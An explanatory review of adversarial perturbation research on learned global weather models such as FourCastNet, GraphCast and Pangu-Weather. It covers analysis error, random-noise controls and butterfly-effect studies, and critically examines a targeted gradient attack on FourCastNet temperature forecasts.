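# Adversarial perturbation studies of learned global weather models

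## Learned weather models and what an adversarial input is

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past states of the atmosphere to predict the next one. The first learned global models with a resolution close to that of operational forecasts appeared in 2022. Within about two years, on most standard accuracy scores, the best of them had overtaken the leading physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion numerically. A learned model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine-learning chip, while a physics-based model takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

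These networks are differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in any input number would affect any number in the forecast. Developers need this property to train the networks. A few research groups have also used it to search for small changes to the starting state, the gridded atmosphere from which a forecast begins, that make the model forecast a storm that will not occur or miss one that will. A change computed to produce a chosen forecast error is called an adversarial perturbation. Whether a perturbation is small should be judged against the error already present in the starting state.

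### The analysis and its errors

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites observe the atmosphere at scattered places and times. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). Forecasting centres use data assimilation to turn these observations into values on a grid. They start from a short forecast launched some hours earlier (the background) and correct it towards the observations, giving more weight to sources with smaller expected errors. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the current atmosphere.

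For a single number the correction is short enough to write down. If the background gives a temperature b with error variance B, and a thermometer at the same place reads y with error variance R, then

analysis = b + K (y − b), where K = B / (B + R).

Suppose the background is 280 K with a typical error of 1 K, and the thermometer reads 281 K with a typical error of 0.5 K. Then the weight K is 0.8 and the analysis is 280.8 K. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the analysis is about 0.45 K, smaller than either. Real systems combine millions of values at once, and each observation also corrects neighbouring points and related variables.

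Background error is the error of the short forecast, and analysis error is the difference between the finished analysis and the true atmosphere. Both can only be estimated, because the true state of the atmosphere is unknown. One method is to run the assimilation several times with slightly altered inputs and measure how much the resulting analyses differ. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, used perturbations from such a set to start their forecasts. A cruder method is to compare a short forecast with the analysis that follows it. Imgrund and colleagues did this with forecasts from GenCast. They set the size limit of their attack as a fraction of the resulting estimate, so the choice affects how large the attack can be.

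Nearly all of this work uses ERA5, a collection of past analyses from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It holds hourly estimates from 1979 onwards on a 0.25-degree grid, roughly 28 km at the equator, and most learned models train on about 40 years of it. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) point to ERA5's known biases and prefer to score forecasts against direct observations when available.

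Ensemble spread is the variation among forecasts started from slightly different states or, in models with built-in randomness, from different random seeds. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread matches the average size of the forecast error, so their ratio is close to 1. Price and colleagues found ratios near 1 for GenCast. They also built an ensemble from GraphCast, which has no internal randomness, by perturbing its starting states. The GraphCast ensemble's ratio stayed below 1 even after they added further perturbations to the ones from ERA5, which means its forecasts were too close together. This result does not rule out that other small changes could move GraphCast's forecasts far.

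These errors vary with height, region and weather, so any single figure is a rule of thumb. In the middle of the troposphere (the lowest ten kilometres or so of the atmosphere), analysis error is roughly 0.5 to 1 K for temperature and 1 to 3 m/s for wind. Background error is somewhat larger. Ensemble spread starts near the size of the analysis error and grows with lead time (the time between the starting state and the moment being forecast), reaching several kelvin and several metres per second by day ten.

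### Four research models, and what the centres run

The adversarial experiments build on a few published models. FourCastNet (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) is a transformer network that mixes information across the globe using Fourier transforms. Pangu-Weather (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) treats height as a third dimension of the data and uses separate networks trained for different time steps. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) passes information along a mesh of triangles laid over the sphere. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, refines random noise into each new state, so it can produce many forecasts from one starting state.

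| Model | Grid | Variables at each point | Time step | Input states | Values per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 0.25° | 20 | 6 hours | 1 | 21 million |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | 69 (5 at 13 levels, 4 at the surface) | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 1 | 72 million |
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 227 (6 at 37 levels, 5 at the surface) | 6 hours | 2 | 236 million |
| GenCast | 0.25° | 84 (6 at 13 levels, 6 at the surface) | 12 hours | 2 | 87 million |

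A single time step is too short for a useful forecast, so the operator repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as its next input. This process is called a rollout. A seven-day forecast takes 28 calls of FourCastNet's network but seven of Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network, which Bi and colleagues trained because errors accumulate with every call. GraphCast and GenCast take the two most recent states as input, so a perturbation can alter two grids.

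ECMWF no longer runs any of the four models daily. Its own learned model, AIFS, went into operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF added an ensemble version of 51 forecasts on 1 July that year (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 it moved both to version 2 and ended its experimental runs of outside models (ECMWF, 2026). The German weather service has run its own model, AICON, since 3 September 2025, according to the forecast site weather.us.

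Other centres still use systems based on the older research models. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three systems on 17 December 2025 (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, AIGFS, as GraphCast with further training on NOAA's own analyses and ECMWF data. The second is an ensemble of 31 learned forecasts, and the third combines those with 31 physics-based ones. Canada's learned model, GEML, is also based on GraphCast. In the hybrid system that Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) launched in May, a physics-based model produces the forecast. Its large-scale patterns are nudged towards GEML's forecast, while smaller-scale patterns evolve by the usual equations. A large-scale error in GEML would therefore pass,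 at least in part, into the physics-based forecast.

Learned models can also react to changes in the analysis that nobody designed to mislead them. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) started several learned models from the analyses of ECMWF's new physics-based system over a two-month period before its May 2026 upgrade. The physics-based forecasts improved, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the older AIFS got worse, while Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed. All three models that got worse had undergone fine-tuning, a final round of training that fits a model closely to recent operational analyses, and the ECMWF team attributes the added sensitivity to that step. These results are average scores, however, and don't measure the worst-case errors that designed perturbations aim to cause.

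### From a mislabelled panda to a false storm

The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, computed from the classifier's gradients, and the classifier then labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

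Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, write the classifier problem as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Weather forecasts have no labels. They consist of millions of continuous numbers, and almost any change to the input alters some of them, so "the output changed" is no longer much of a finding. The experimenter has to say which forecast would count as the wrong one and how near the model must come to it. The general problem is then

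minimise D( f(x + d), y ) over d, subject to size(d) ≤ e.

Here x is the starting state, d the perturbation, f the whole rollout to the chosen lead time, y the target, and D a measure of distance from the target. The limit e is the perturbation budget. Arif and colleagues take D to be the sum of squared differences between the forecast and a complete target state. Imgrund and colleagues score only one quantity in one region. In their example, they look for the perturbation that maximizes the lowest forecast wind speed in a box around London, without using a target state.

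Both are targeted attacks, since they steer the forecast to a specified outcome. An untargeted attack only pushes the forecast far from what it would have been, in any direction.

Both are also white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Imgrund and colleagues point out that developers generally publish the leading weather models, so attackers can often get this access. ECMWF also releases the software for AIFS so that users can run it themselves. An attacker without the weights has to compute a perturbation on one model and rely on it transferring, which means that it also works on another model. NOAA's AIGFS is an intermediate case. It is a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, which is public, but fine-tuning has changed the weights, so a perturbation computed on the original GraphCast would still have to transfer.

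The word "size" needs a definition as well, because a state mixes kelvins with metres per second. Experimenters usually divide each variable by its standard deviation in the dataset. In these standardised units, a change of 0.1 in temperature means a tenth of temperature's standard deviation. Two measures of the whole perturbation are common:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.
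- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

Limits on the l-infinity norm and the l2 norm permit very different perturbations. Changing each of FourCastNet's 21 million input values by 0.01 standard deviations gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of about 46. An l2 limit of 46 would also allow a change of 46 standard deviations at one point and no change elsewhere, which any forecaster would notice. Imgrund and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the perturbation in each variable and require its mean to be zero. This amounts to an l2 limit for each variable, with no separate limit on the change at a single grid point.

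### Following the gradient

With tens of millions of values to choose, trial and error is hopeless. The gradient of D lists, for every value in the starting state, how fast D would rise or fall if that value increased. For a rollout of T steps the chain rule gives it as a product,

gradient at the start = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Tᵀ × gradient at the end,

where J_k is the table of sensitivities of step k's output to its input, and the raised T marks a transpose. The software works from right to left. It first finds how the final forecast would have to change to approach the target, then carries that answer back one time step after another until it arrives at the starting state. Long rollouts need a lot of memory, since the software must store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. In GenCast the noise refinement within each step makes the exact calculation impractical, and its attackers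 use an approximation.

Training also uses this backward pass. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast through rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. Meteorologists have long made the same kind of calculation, called adjoint modelling, with physics-based models to find where a forecast is most sensitive to its starting state.

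The simplest way to use the gradient is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced with the panda:

d = −e × sign(gradient).

It moves every input value by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction reduces D. If D changed along a straight line within the budget, no other perturbation with the same l-infinity norm would do better. (Under an l2 budget the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length e.)

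Projected gradient descent replaces the single large step with many small ones. In each round, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current perturbed state, takes a short step against it, and projects the result back inside the budget. For an l-infinity budget, projecting means clipping every value of the perturbation to the range from −e to e. For an l2 budget, it means shrinking the whole perturbation when its length exceeds e. The projection can also enforce other rules. Arif and colleagues use it to set to zero all changes outside a chosen region and a chosen set of variables.

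A toy model with two variables shows the arithmetic. Let t be temperature and w wind, both as departures from average in standardised units, and let one time step be

new t = t + w
new w = 0.5t + w.

From a starting state of t = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the first step gives (0.3, 0.2) and the second gives (0.5, 0.35). The attacker wants a wind of 1 after two steps and does not care about temperature, so D = (w − 1)², which is 0.42 for the unperturbed forecast.

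At the end of the rollout, the slope of D is 2 × (0.35 − 1) = −1.3 for wind and zero for temperature. In the second step, temperature fed into the final wind with a weight of 0.5 and wind with a weight of 1, so the slopes before that step are −0.65 for temperature and −1.3 for wind. Going back through the first step gives −0.65 − 0.65 = −1.3 for temperature and −0.65 − 1.3 = −1.95 for wind. Both slopes are negative, so raising either starting value brings the forecast nearer to the target.

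With a budget of 0.1, the fast gradient sign method adds 0.1 to both inputs. The starting state becomes (0.3, 0.2), and the forecast after two steps is (0.85, 0.6). Wind has risen by 0.25, two and a half times the change to either input, and D has dropped to 0.16. Projected gradient descent with a step length of 0.1 would compute changes of 0.13 and 0.195, clip both to 0.1, and produce the same starting state. More rounds would not help, because the toy model is linear and the slopes keep their signs. In a real network the slopes change with the state, which is why attackers use repeated steps.

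Adding 0.1 to temperature and subtracting 0.1 from wind gives a perturbation the same size as the first by either norm, but the final wind is 0.30, slightly further from the target than with no perturbation. Choosing the two signs at random would give the best pair one time in four, but with 21 million values to set, random choice has practically no chance of finding the best pattern.

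## Random noise in the starting state, the control experiment

An adversarial perturbation matters only if it harms the forecast more than an accidental error of the same size. The control is to add random noise to the starting state and measure how much the forecast changes. Researchers have run this experiment several times, mostly to build ensembles or to study how errors grow. In most tests, the learned model removed much of the noise, and very small errors grew far more slowly than in a physics-based model.

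### Independent noise at every grid point

Pathak and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022, on FourCastNet. They added Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to the starting state, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in standardised units and a separate draw for every grid point and variable. They ran the model from a set of these states and averaged the forecasts. Arif and colleagues report that the average stayed close to the forecast from the unperturbed state, and take this as a sign that FourCastNet is insensitive to small random changes.

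The worldwide standard deviation of temperature a few kilometres up is more than 10 K, so noise of 0.3 standardised units is at least 3 K, several times the typical analysis error. But the test reveals little about the worst single forecast, because shifts in individual forecasts can cancel in an ensemble average. If one forecast shifts a storm east and another shifts it west, the average may hardly change.

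Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues reported a more detailed test in December 2025, in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*. They used the second version of FourCastNet, which has 73 variables, without retraining it on noisy data. Their 84-hour forecasts started from the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018, as Hurricane Florence approached the United States. To this state they added noise with a standard deviation of 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 or 50% of each variable's standard deviation, and they repeated the forecast 30 times at each level. They took the point of lowest sea-level pressure as the storm's centre and averaged its distance from the true position over the forecast.

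With up to 10% noise, the error in Florence's track stayed low and hardly changed. It grew at noise levels of 20% and above, though even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model made Florence too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero, so noise can't be the main cause. Anyone claiming that a perturbation weakened a storm in this model would have to show weakening beyond this bias.

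With little or no noise, the spread of pressure errors around the storm grew during the forecast, as it normally does. With 20% noise or more, it shrank, because the model removed the added noise faster than new errors appeared. After 84 hours, 99% of sea-level pressure errors worldwide were within 7.5 hPa for noise of up to 20%, and within 15 hPa for 50%.

Independent noise is easy to remove because errors at neighbouring points largely cancel when averaged. FourCastNet divides the grid into small square patches, such as the 8 by 8 points in Pathak and colleagues' example. The average of 64 independent values has one-eighth of the noise of a single value, so noise of 0.3 becomes about 0.04. The network doesn't literally average each patch, but it can suppress noise in a similar way because weather fields vary smoothly and broad patterns carry most of the information useful for a forecast.

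Lizerbram and colleagues also tried noise with a nonzero average, which shifts a whole field up or down. Those forecasts turned to nonsense within a few time steps. The team suggests that the shifted values no longer match the averages used to standardise the input, and that the offset then grows as it passes through the network. The shifts were far larger than the zero-mean noise as well as more coherent, so the result does not show that a coherent pattern is more harmful than a scattered one. The team set each shift as a percentage of the variable's mean, and the smallest tested, 2%, changes sea-level pressure by about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth, which is more than the variable's standard deviation.

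A second experiment replaced the real atmosphere in the starting state with random numbers drawn from four distributions scaled to resemble ERA5. After 84 hours, the maps of sea-level pressure were smooth and looked like weather. Most other fields also became less noisy, but surface pressure kept much of its initial noise, and relative humidity at 100 hPa (about 16 km up) still had negative values, which are physically impossible. A smooth, plausible forecast is therefore weak evidence that the starting state was sound.

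These results come from one storm, one starting time and one model. The noise also differs from real analysis error, which cancels less easily because data assimilation tends to spread it over hundreds of kilometres.

### The butterfly effect and how fast errors should grow

Meteorologists who study predictability use "the butterfly effect" to mean that the smaller an error in the starting state, the faster it grows. This is more specific than the popular idea that a flap of wings can set off a distant storm. If errors do grow this way, even nearly perfect observations could not extend forecasts beyond a fixed limit, usually put at about two weeks.

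Chaos alone does not imply a limit. Suppose every error doubled each day whatever its size. An error of size e would then reach the largest tolerable size E after

log₂(E / e) days.

Every thousandfold reduction in the starting error would add ten days of useful forecast, so only the cost of those reductions would limit how far ahead forecasts could reach.

Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere behaves differently, because small motions evolve faster than large ones. An error in one thundercloud can spoil the forecast for the surrounding clouds within hours, then spread more slowly to weather systems and finally to the planetary flow. Suppose, for illustration, that the last jump in scale takes four days, the one before it two days, and each earlier jump half as long as the next. The total stays under eight days, however small the scale at which the error begins.

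Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces this accelerating growth. They compared it with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, which they ran at grid spacings of 20 km and 2.5 km. The 2.5 km grid is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. All forecasts began on 26 June 2021, which they chose for its strong thunderstorms over North America.

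For noise they used the differences between members of ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations, a realistic sample of current uncertainty. In one set of runs they added these differences at full size, and in another they first divided them by 1,000. They then measured how far the forecasts in each ensemble spread apart, using the winds about 9 km up:

difference kinetic energy = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the eastward and northward wind and var is the variance across the ensemble. Because this is a squared quantity, a hundredfold increase means that wind differences have grown tenfold.

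With full-size noise, the two models roughly agreed. In ICON, the difference energy grew by a factor of about 1.7 per day from the start. In Pangu-Weather, it fell during the first day, because the 24-hour network smooths out features smaller than about 500 km, and then grew by a factor of about 2.2 per day. After three days, the difference energy in ICON was 1.9 times that in Pangu-Weather.

With the tiny noise, the difference energy in the 2.5 km version of ICON rose by about five orders of magnitude in the first 12 hours. But in Pangu-Weather it rose only 3.1-fold in three days, similar to the 2.3-fold rise from full-size noise, and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. The winds in Pangu-Weather's forecasts differed from each other about 300 times less than they should have.

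Pangu-Weather's maps of where the forecasts disagreed were similar for both noise levels, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.21 in the 20 km version of ICON, because different processes drive the growth of small and large errors. Pangu-Weather's response was therefore roughly linear over a thousandfold range of noise, with smaller noise producing much the same pattern of error at a lower amplitude.

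### Other models, rounding errors and the time step

In a follow-up study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) gave the same tiny noise to six models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNetv2, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid in which a conventional solver computes the air's motion and a neural network handles processes such as clouds. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth. The other four showed fast early growth when run on graphics processors, the usual hardware, but it was spread evenly over the map and unrelated to rainfall.

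Most of the fast growth came from the computer's arithmetic. On an ordinary processor it disappeared in FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, and in GraphCast the difference energy was about five times lower. GenCast could not be run that way. Graphics processors often round numbers more coarsely, and their results can vary slightly from run to run even with identical input. These errors are negligible at realistic noise levels, but in an experiment with very small perturbations they could be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. The experimenter should therefore repeat the unperturbed forecast on the same hardware and check that nothing changes.

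Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. An analysis differs from the true atmosphere by far more than the tiny noise they added, so a network trained on analyses has no examples of how such small differences develop. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute it to the training data, but to coarse-graining rather than analysis error. They found the same slow error growth in networks trained on climate simulation output, which involves no data assimilation and so has no analysis error. They argue that coarse-graining removes small, fast motions from the training data, and with them the route by which small errors reach the large scales.

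Their cleanest evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a system of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. The team trained networks of identical design on different portions of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. When a network was trained on every variable at every time step, small errors grew rapidly, as they do in the original equations, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

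Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather itself. Its four networks normally work in combination, with the 24-hour network covering most of the forecast. They ran each network on its own from 24 starting dates, adding smooth random noise of up to 0.1 standardised units. With the 24-hour network, small errors grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. Errors grew fast with the 1-hour network, and smaller ones grew faster. Forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

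The team does not claim that the 1-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect. Part of the growth at high latitudes comes from the model becoming unstable, and the fastest early growth doesn't necessarily occur where it rains. Still, a learned model's tolerance of random noise evidently depends on its time step and training data, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

### Why a model can damp noise and still amplify an attack

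It seems hard to explain how a carefully chosen small change could produce a false storm when random noise of 0.3 standardised units hardly disturbs FourCastNet's average forecast and tiny errors grow slowly in Pangu-Weather.

Random noise changes a forecast less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size because the starting state has so many dimensions. A perturbation to a state with n values is an arrow in n-dimensional space, and the model stretches arrows in some directions and shrinks them in others. An attacker can point the whole arrow in the direction that stretches most. Random noise is spread across all n dimensions, so when n is large, only a small part of it lies along any given direction.

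Take a linear model in which a single pattern grows fivefold per step and every pattern at right angles to it shrinks by half. Start with a perturbation of length 1, measured by the l2 norm. If it is random, its component along the growing pattern is typically 1/√n. After one step its typical length is

√( (5² + (n − 1) × 0.5²) / n ).

An optimised perturbation of the same length lies entirely along the growing pattern, so after one step its length is 5 for any n.

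| Values in the state | Part of random noise along the growing pattern | Length after one step, random | Length after one step, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 21 million | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 5 |

With four input values, random noise grows, so the test would show that the model is sensitive. With 21 million, the size of FourCastNet's input, the noise would shrink by half and the test would not reveal the growing pattern. In a linear model, random noise grows by the root mean square of all the growth factors, while an attack finds the largest one. Meteorologists call the fastest-growing directions singular vectors. Selz and Craig think most learned models reproduce the large-scale ones, although they did not test this themselves.

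Adding more growing patterns makes little difference. If 1,000 patterns out of a million grew fivefold and the rest still halved, random noise of length 1 would shrink to about 0.52.

The example also accounts for the fall and later rise in Pangu-Weather's spread. When the step is repeated in the model with 21 million values, the length of the random noise goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.15, 0.68 and 3.4. The noise shrinks while the damped part dies away, then grows once the small part along the growing pattern becomes the larger one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues make the same point about chaotic systems in general, where almost any tiny perturbation ends up growing at the fastest available rate. An attack grows from the first step because it starts along the growing pattern. In the toy model, its component along that pattern is about 4,600 times (the square root of 21 million) as large as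 that of random noise at every step. In a real forecast, this ratio would shrink once the errors became as large as ordinary differences in the weather, since growth levels off there.

The size of the advantage in practice depends on the noise used for comparison. The figure of 4,600 is for independent noise at every grid point, which gives the largest advantage. If the noise instead varies only over distances of 500 km or more, about 2,000 patches of that width cover the Earth's surface. With 20 variables, that makes about 40,000 independent values, and the advantage falls to about 200. This smoother noise is also closer to real analysis error.

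A fair control would therefore use noise with the same size and smoothness as the attack, in the same variables and region, and would report the worst of many random forecasts as well as their average. Arif and colleagues did not do this for FourCastNet. They compared Pathak and colleagues' noise test with a perturbation they had optimised without limiting its size, so the difference in results could come from the perturbation's size as well as its direction.

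## Pushing a FourCastNet temperature forecast toward a chosen target

Arif and colleagues tried to make FourCastNet produce a temperature forecast of their choosing, using a method they named Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization (WAAPO). According to Arif's CV, the work was done during an internship at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory between May and August 2024. In their view, such an attack could cause a false heat warning or hide a real heatwave. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) report no instance of such an attack outside theoretical settings in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF.

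*Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024) applied the fast gradient sign method to the public version of FourCastNet without aiming for a particular forecast. The forecast's root-mean-square error was higher than with random noise or with the unaltered starting state. WAAPO's task is harder because the forecast has to go wrong in a specified way.

### The attack without limits

Arif and colleagues took one ERA5 state and a 24-hour forecast, which FourCastNet reaches in four six-hour steps. As the target y they chose the state of the atmosphere at 120 hours, four days later than the moment being forecast. Writing f₄ for four steps of the model, they looked for the perturbation d that minimises

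‖ f₄(x + d) − y ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between forecast and target over all 20 variables and every grid point. They set no limit on the size of d and let it alter every variable.

The attack worked. The paper's maps of temperature differences show that the perturbed 24-hour forecast is closer to the 120-hour target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. Both times fall at the same hour of the day, so the daily cycle of heating and cooling can't explain why their temperatures differ.

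However, an attack with no size limit was bound to work, even on a perfect model. The paper describes the target as the forecast 120 hours after the start, which is the model's 20th step. An attacker could therefore skip the optimisation and choose

d = f₁₆(x) − x.

This replaces the starting state with the model's own forecast for 96 hours. Four more steps bring the model to 120 hours and exactly to the target. If the target is instead the ERA5 state at 120 hours, starting from the ERA5 state at 96 hours leaves only the ordinary error of a one-day forecast. A physics-based model would respond in the same way. Arif and colleagues conclude that weather prediction models are inherently non-robust to arbitrary perturbations, but a useful model's forecast has to change when it starts from another day's weather.

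The experiment shows that an optimiser can find a suitable perturbation by working backwards through four steps of the network. Mahendran and colleagues see this as the main difference between learned and physics-based models. They argue that an attacker could in principle mislead a physics-based model too, but that finding the perturbation would take far more time and computing.

### Penalties on extreme and uneven fields

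Arif and colleagues call their first attack naive, since a meteorologist could easily spot the altered data. They then restricted the perturbation to a few variables and one region, and added two penalties to the loss to keep the fields realistic and smooth:

L(d) = ‖ f_T(x + d) − y ‖² + 0.01 Σ max(0, peak(Z) − m) + 0.01 Σ max(0, TV(Z) − v).

Here Z is the field of one variable at one time step, and both sums run over all 20 variables and over steps 0 to T − 1. Peak(Z) is the largest absolute value in the field, and TV(Z) is the field's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring grid points. According to the text, the limit m is the largest value the variable reaches over a five-day forecast, and the limit v is its average total variation over the same period. A field is penalised only if its peak exceeds m or its total variation exceeds v.

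The row of values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages speckle. But the gradual rise 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 also has a total variation of 1, so the penalty doesn't favour a gentle slope over a sharp edge of the same height.

Neither penalty measures the perturbation itself, because Z at step 0 is the whole perturbed starting field, including the real weather. Each variable has a single worldwide limit. For temperature, that limit comes from the most extreme place on the map, so the attack could change the temperature in the Amazon by tens of degrees without exceeding it.

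The penalty on extreme values also has very little weight. If the forecast misses the target by 0.1 standardised units everywhere, the first term of the loss, summed over about 20.8 million values, is about 208,000. If every variable exceeded its limit by a full standard deviation at all four steps, the penalty would add 0.8. The total-variation penalty can grow larger. Doubling the allowed variation of surface temperature at all four steps would add about 1,100. These figures assume that the code sums the squared differences, as the printed formula does. If it averages them, the first term shrinks by a factor of 20 million and the penalties dominate.

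The limits the paper lists also don't match its text. For 19 of the 20 variables, the listed m is below 0.00001, which cannot be the largest value in a standardised weather field. It looks more like the smallest absolute value. With limits that low, the penalty would apply at every iteration and reduce the peaks of ordinary weather as well as those the attack creates. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle both points first.

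### The search

The search starts with d = 0 and runs for 1,000 iterations. Each iteration reruns the forecast, updates d using the gradient of the loss, and then applies the projection step, which cancels any change outside the chosen variables and region.

Unlike the projection in standard projected gradient descent, this one doesn't limit the size of the change at the remaining points, and the optimiser, Adam, doesn't either. Adam scales each update by a running average of recent gradients, so with the learning rate of 0.01 each value moves by roughly 0.01 standard deviations per iteration, regardless of the gradient's size. A value that kept moving in the same direction could change by about ten standard deviations in 1,000 iterations.

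The attack takes little compute. Pathak and colleagues report that FourCastNet produces a week-long forecast, or 28 steps, in under two seconds. At that speed, the 4,000 forward steps would take less than five minutes. Backward passes usually take about twice as long as forward ones, so the whole attack might take 15 minutes on similar hardware.

When Arif and colleagues first restricted the attack to chosen variables, the gradients exploded, growing so large that the loss jumped around and the search failed to settle. They attribute the problem to the masking but do not explain how it arises. One plausible cause is that a state with altered temperatures but unaltered winds and pressures is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to it erratically. Because the backward pass multiplies sensitivities across steps, sensitivities five times too large at each of four steps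 would make the gradient 625 times too large.

They fixed this with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold without changing its direction. Clipping limits how far one bad gradient can distort Adam's running averages, but it doesn't limit the size of the final perturbation. They also adjusted the learning rate during the search.

### One variable, then one continent

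In the first restricted attack, Arif and colleagues changed only the temperature 2 metres above the ground, worldwide. They report that the resulting forecast resembled the one from the unconstrained attack. They also count it as a success that the attack left correlated variables such as surface pressure and wind unchanged. The projection guarantees this in the starting state, but those variables could still change in the forecast, because every layer of FourCastNet mixes information between variables. The maps the paper discusses show only temperature, so readers can't check this.

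The attack altered temperature in the starting state to change the forecast temperature in the same places a day later, so some of the initial change could simply have persisted. Showing that the model amplified the perturbation would require comparing the initial change with the resulting change in the forecast, but the paper gives no figure for the forecast change.

The second restricted attack changed the same variable only within a patch of 200 by 300 grid points over South America, from 15°N to 60°S and from 85°W to 35°W. The patch covers about 8% of the Earth's surface, more than twice the area of the continent. The perturbation appeared on the map as a coarse, obvious block without the smoothness penalty and looked more diffuse with it.

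This attack partly succeeded. On the paper's maps, the forecast temperatures changed only in South America, but Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the new pattern there did not resemble the target. They suggest that the model's spatial mixing dilutes a local perturbation over time.

FourCastNet's Fourier transforms mean that a change in one place can affect every other place within a single step. If much of the perturbation spread this way, the forecast should change somewhat across the rest of the world, though the change might be too small at any one point to see on a map.

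The loss could also explain why the attack missed its target. As printed, its first term compares the forecast with the target for all 20 variables at every point on Earth. Temperatures inside the patch make up only about one in 350 of those values, so matching them closely would lower the loss only slightly, and larger errors elsewhere could cancel that gain. Arif and colleagues could test this by restricting the term to temperatures inside the patch. If the attack still missed, that would support the explanation based on mixing.

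### The comparison with random noise

Arif and colleagues say their perturbations are smaller than the random noise FourCastNet tolerates. They divide the l2 norm of each perturbation by that of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and get 0.565 for the worldwide attack and 0.105 for the patch.

These ratios compare totals over very different numbers of values. The noise alters all 20 variables everywhere, while the worldwide attack alters one. With the formula as printed, the typical change at each grid point in that attack is

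0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations,

about two and a half times the noise. In the patch attack, the same calculation gives about 0.59, or twice the noise. For temperature near the ground, both amount to more than 10 K. Worldwide temperatures four days apart typically differ by only a few kelvin, so the attack may have put in a larger change than it was trying to get out.

The ratios therefore do not show that FourCastNet is more sensitive to WAAPO's perturbations than to noise of equal strength. The test with the fast gradient sign method is more relevant because it compared the forecast error from an attack with the error from random noise.

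### How far one starting state goes

The paper describes only one starting state, the first sample in its 2018 data, and reports no average over other dates or count of successes and failures. That state was not in FourCastNet's training data, because Pathak and colleagues trained the model on the years 1979 to 2015 and kept 2018 for testing. But error growth depends on the day's weather, so one date is not enough to tell how often the attack would work. The paper links to a code repository, which should make it easier for others to try more dates.

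The evidence for the forecasts themselves consists of maps. A reader can see that the perturbed forecast is nearer to the target than to the truth, but not by how much. One simple measure would be the share of the distance to the target that the attack removes,

1 − D(perturbed forecast, target) / D(unperturbed forecast, target).

A value of 0 would mean no progress toward the target, and 1 would mean a perfect match. Reporting this share for many starting dates would show how well the attack works, and comparing it with the share for matched random noise would show whether its success depends on the optimised pattern.

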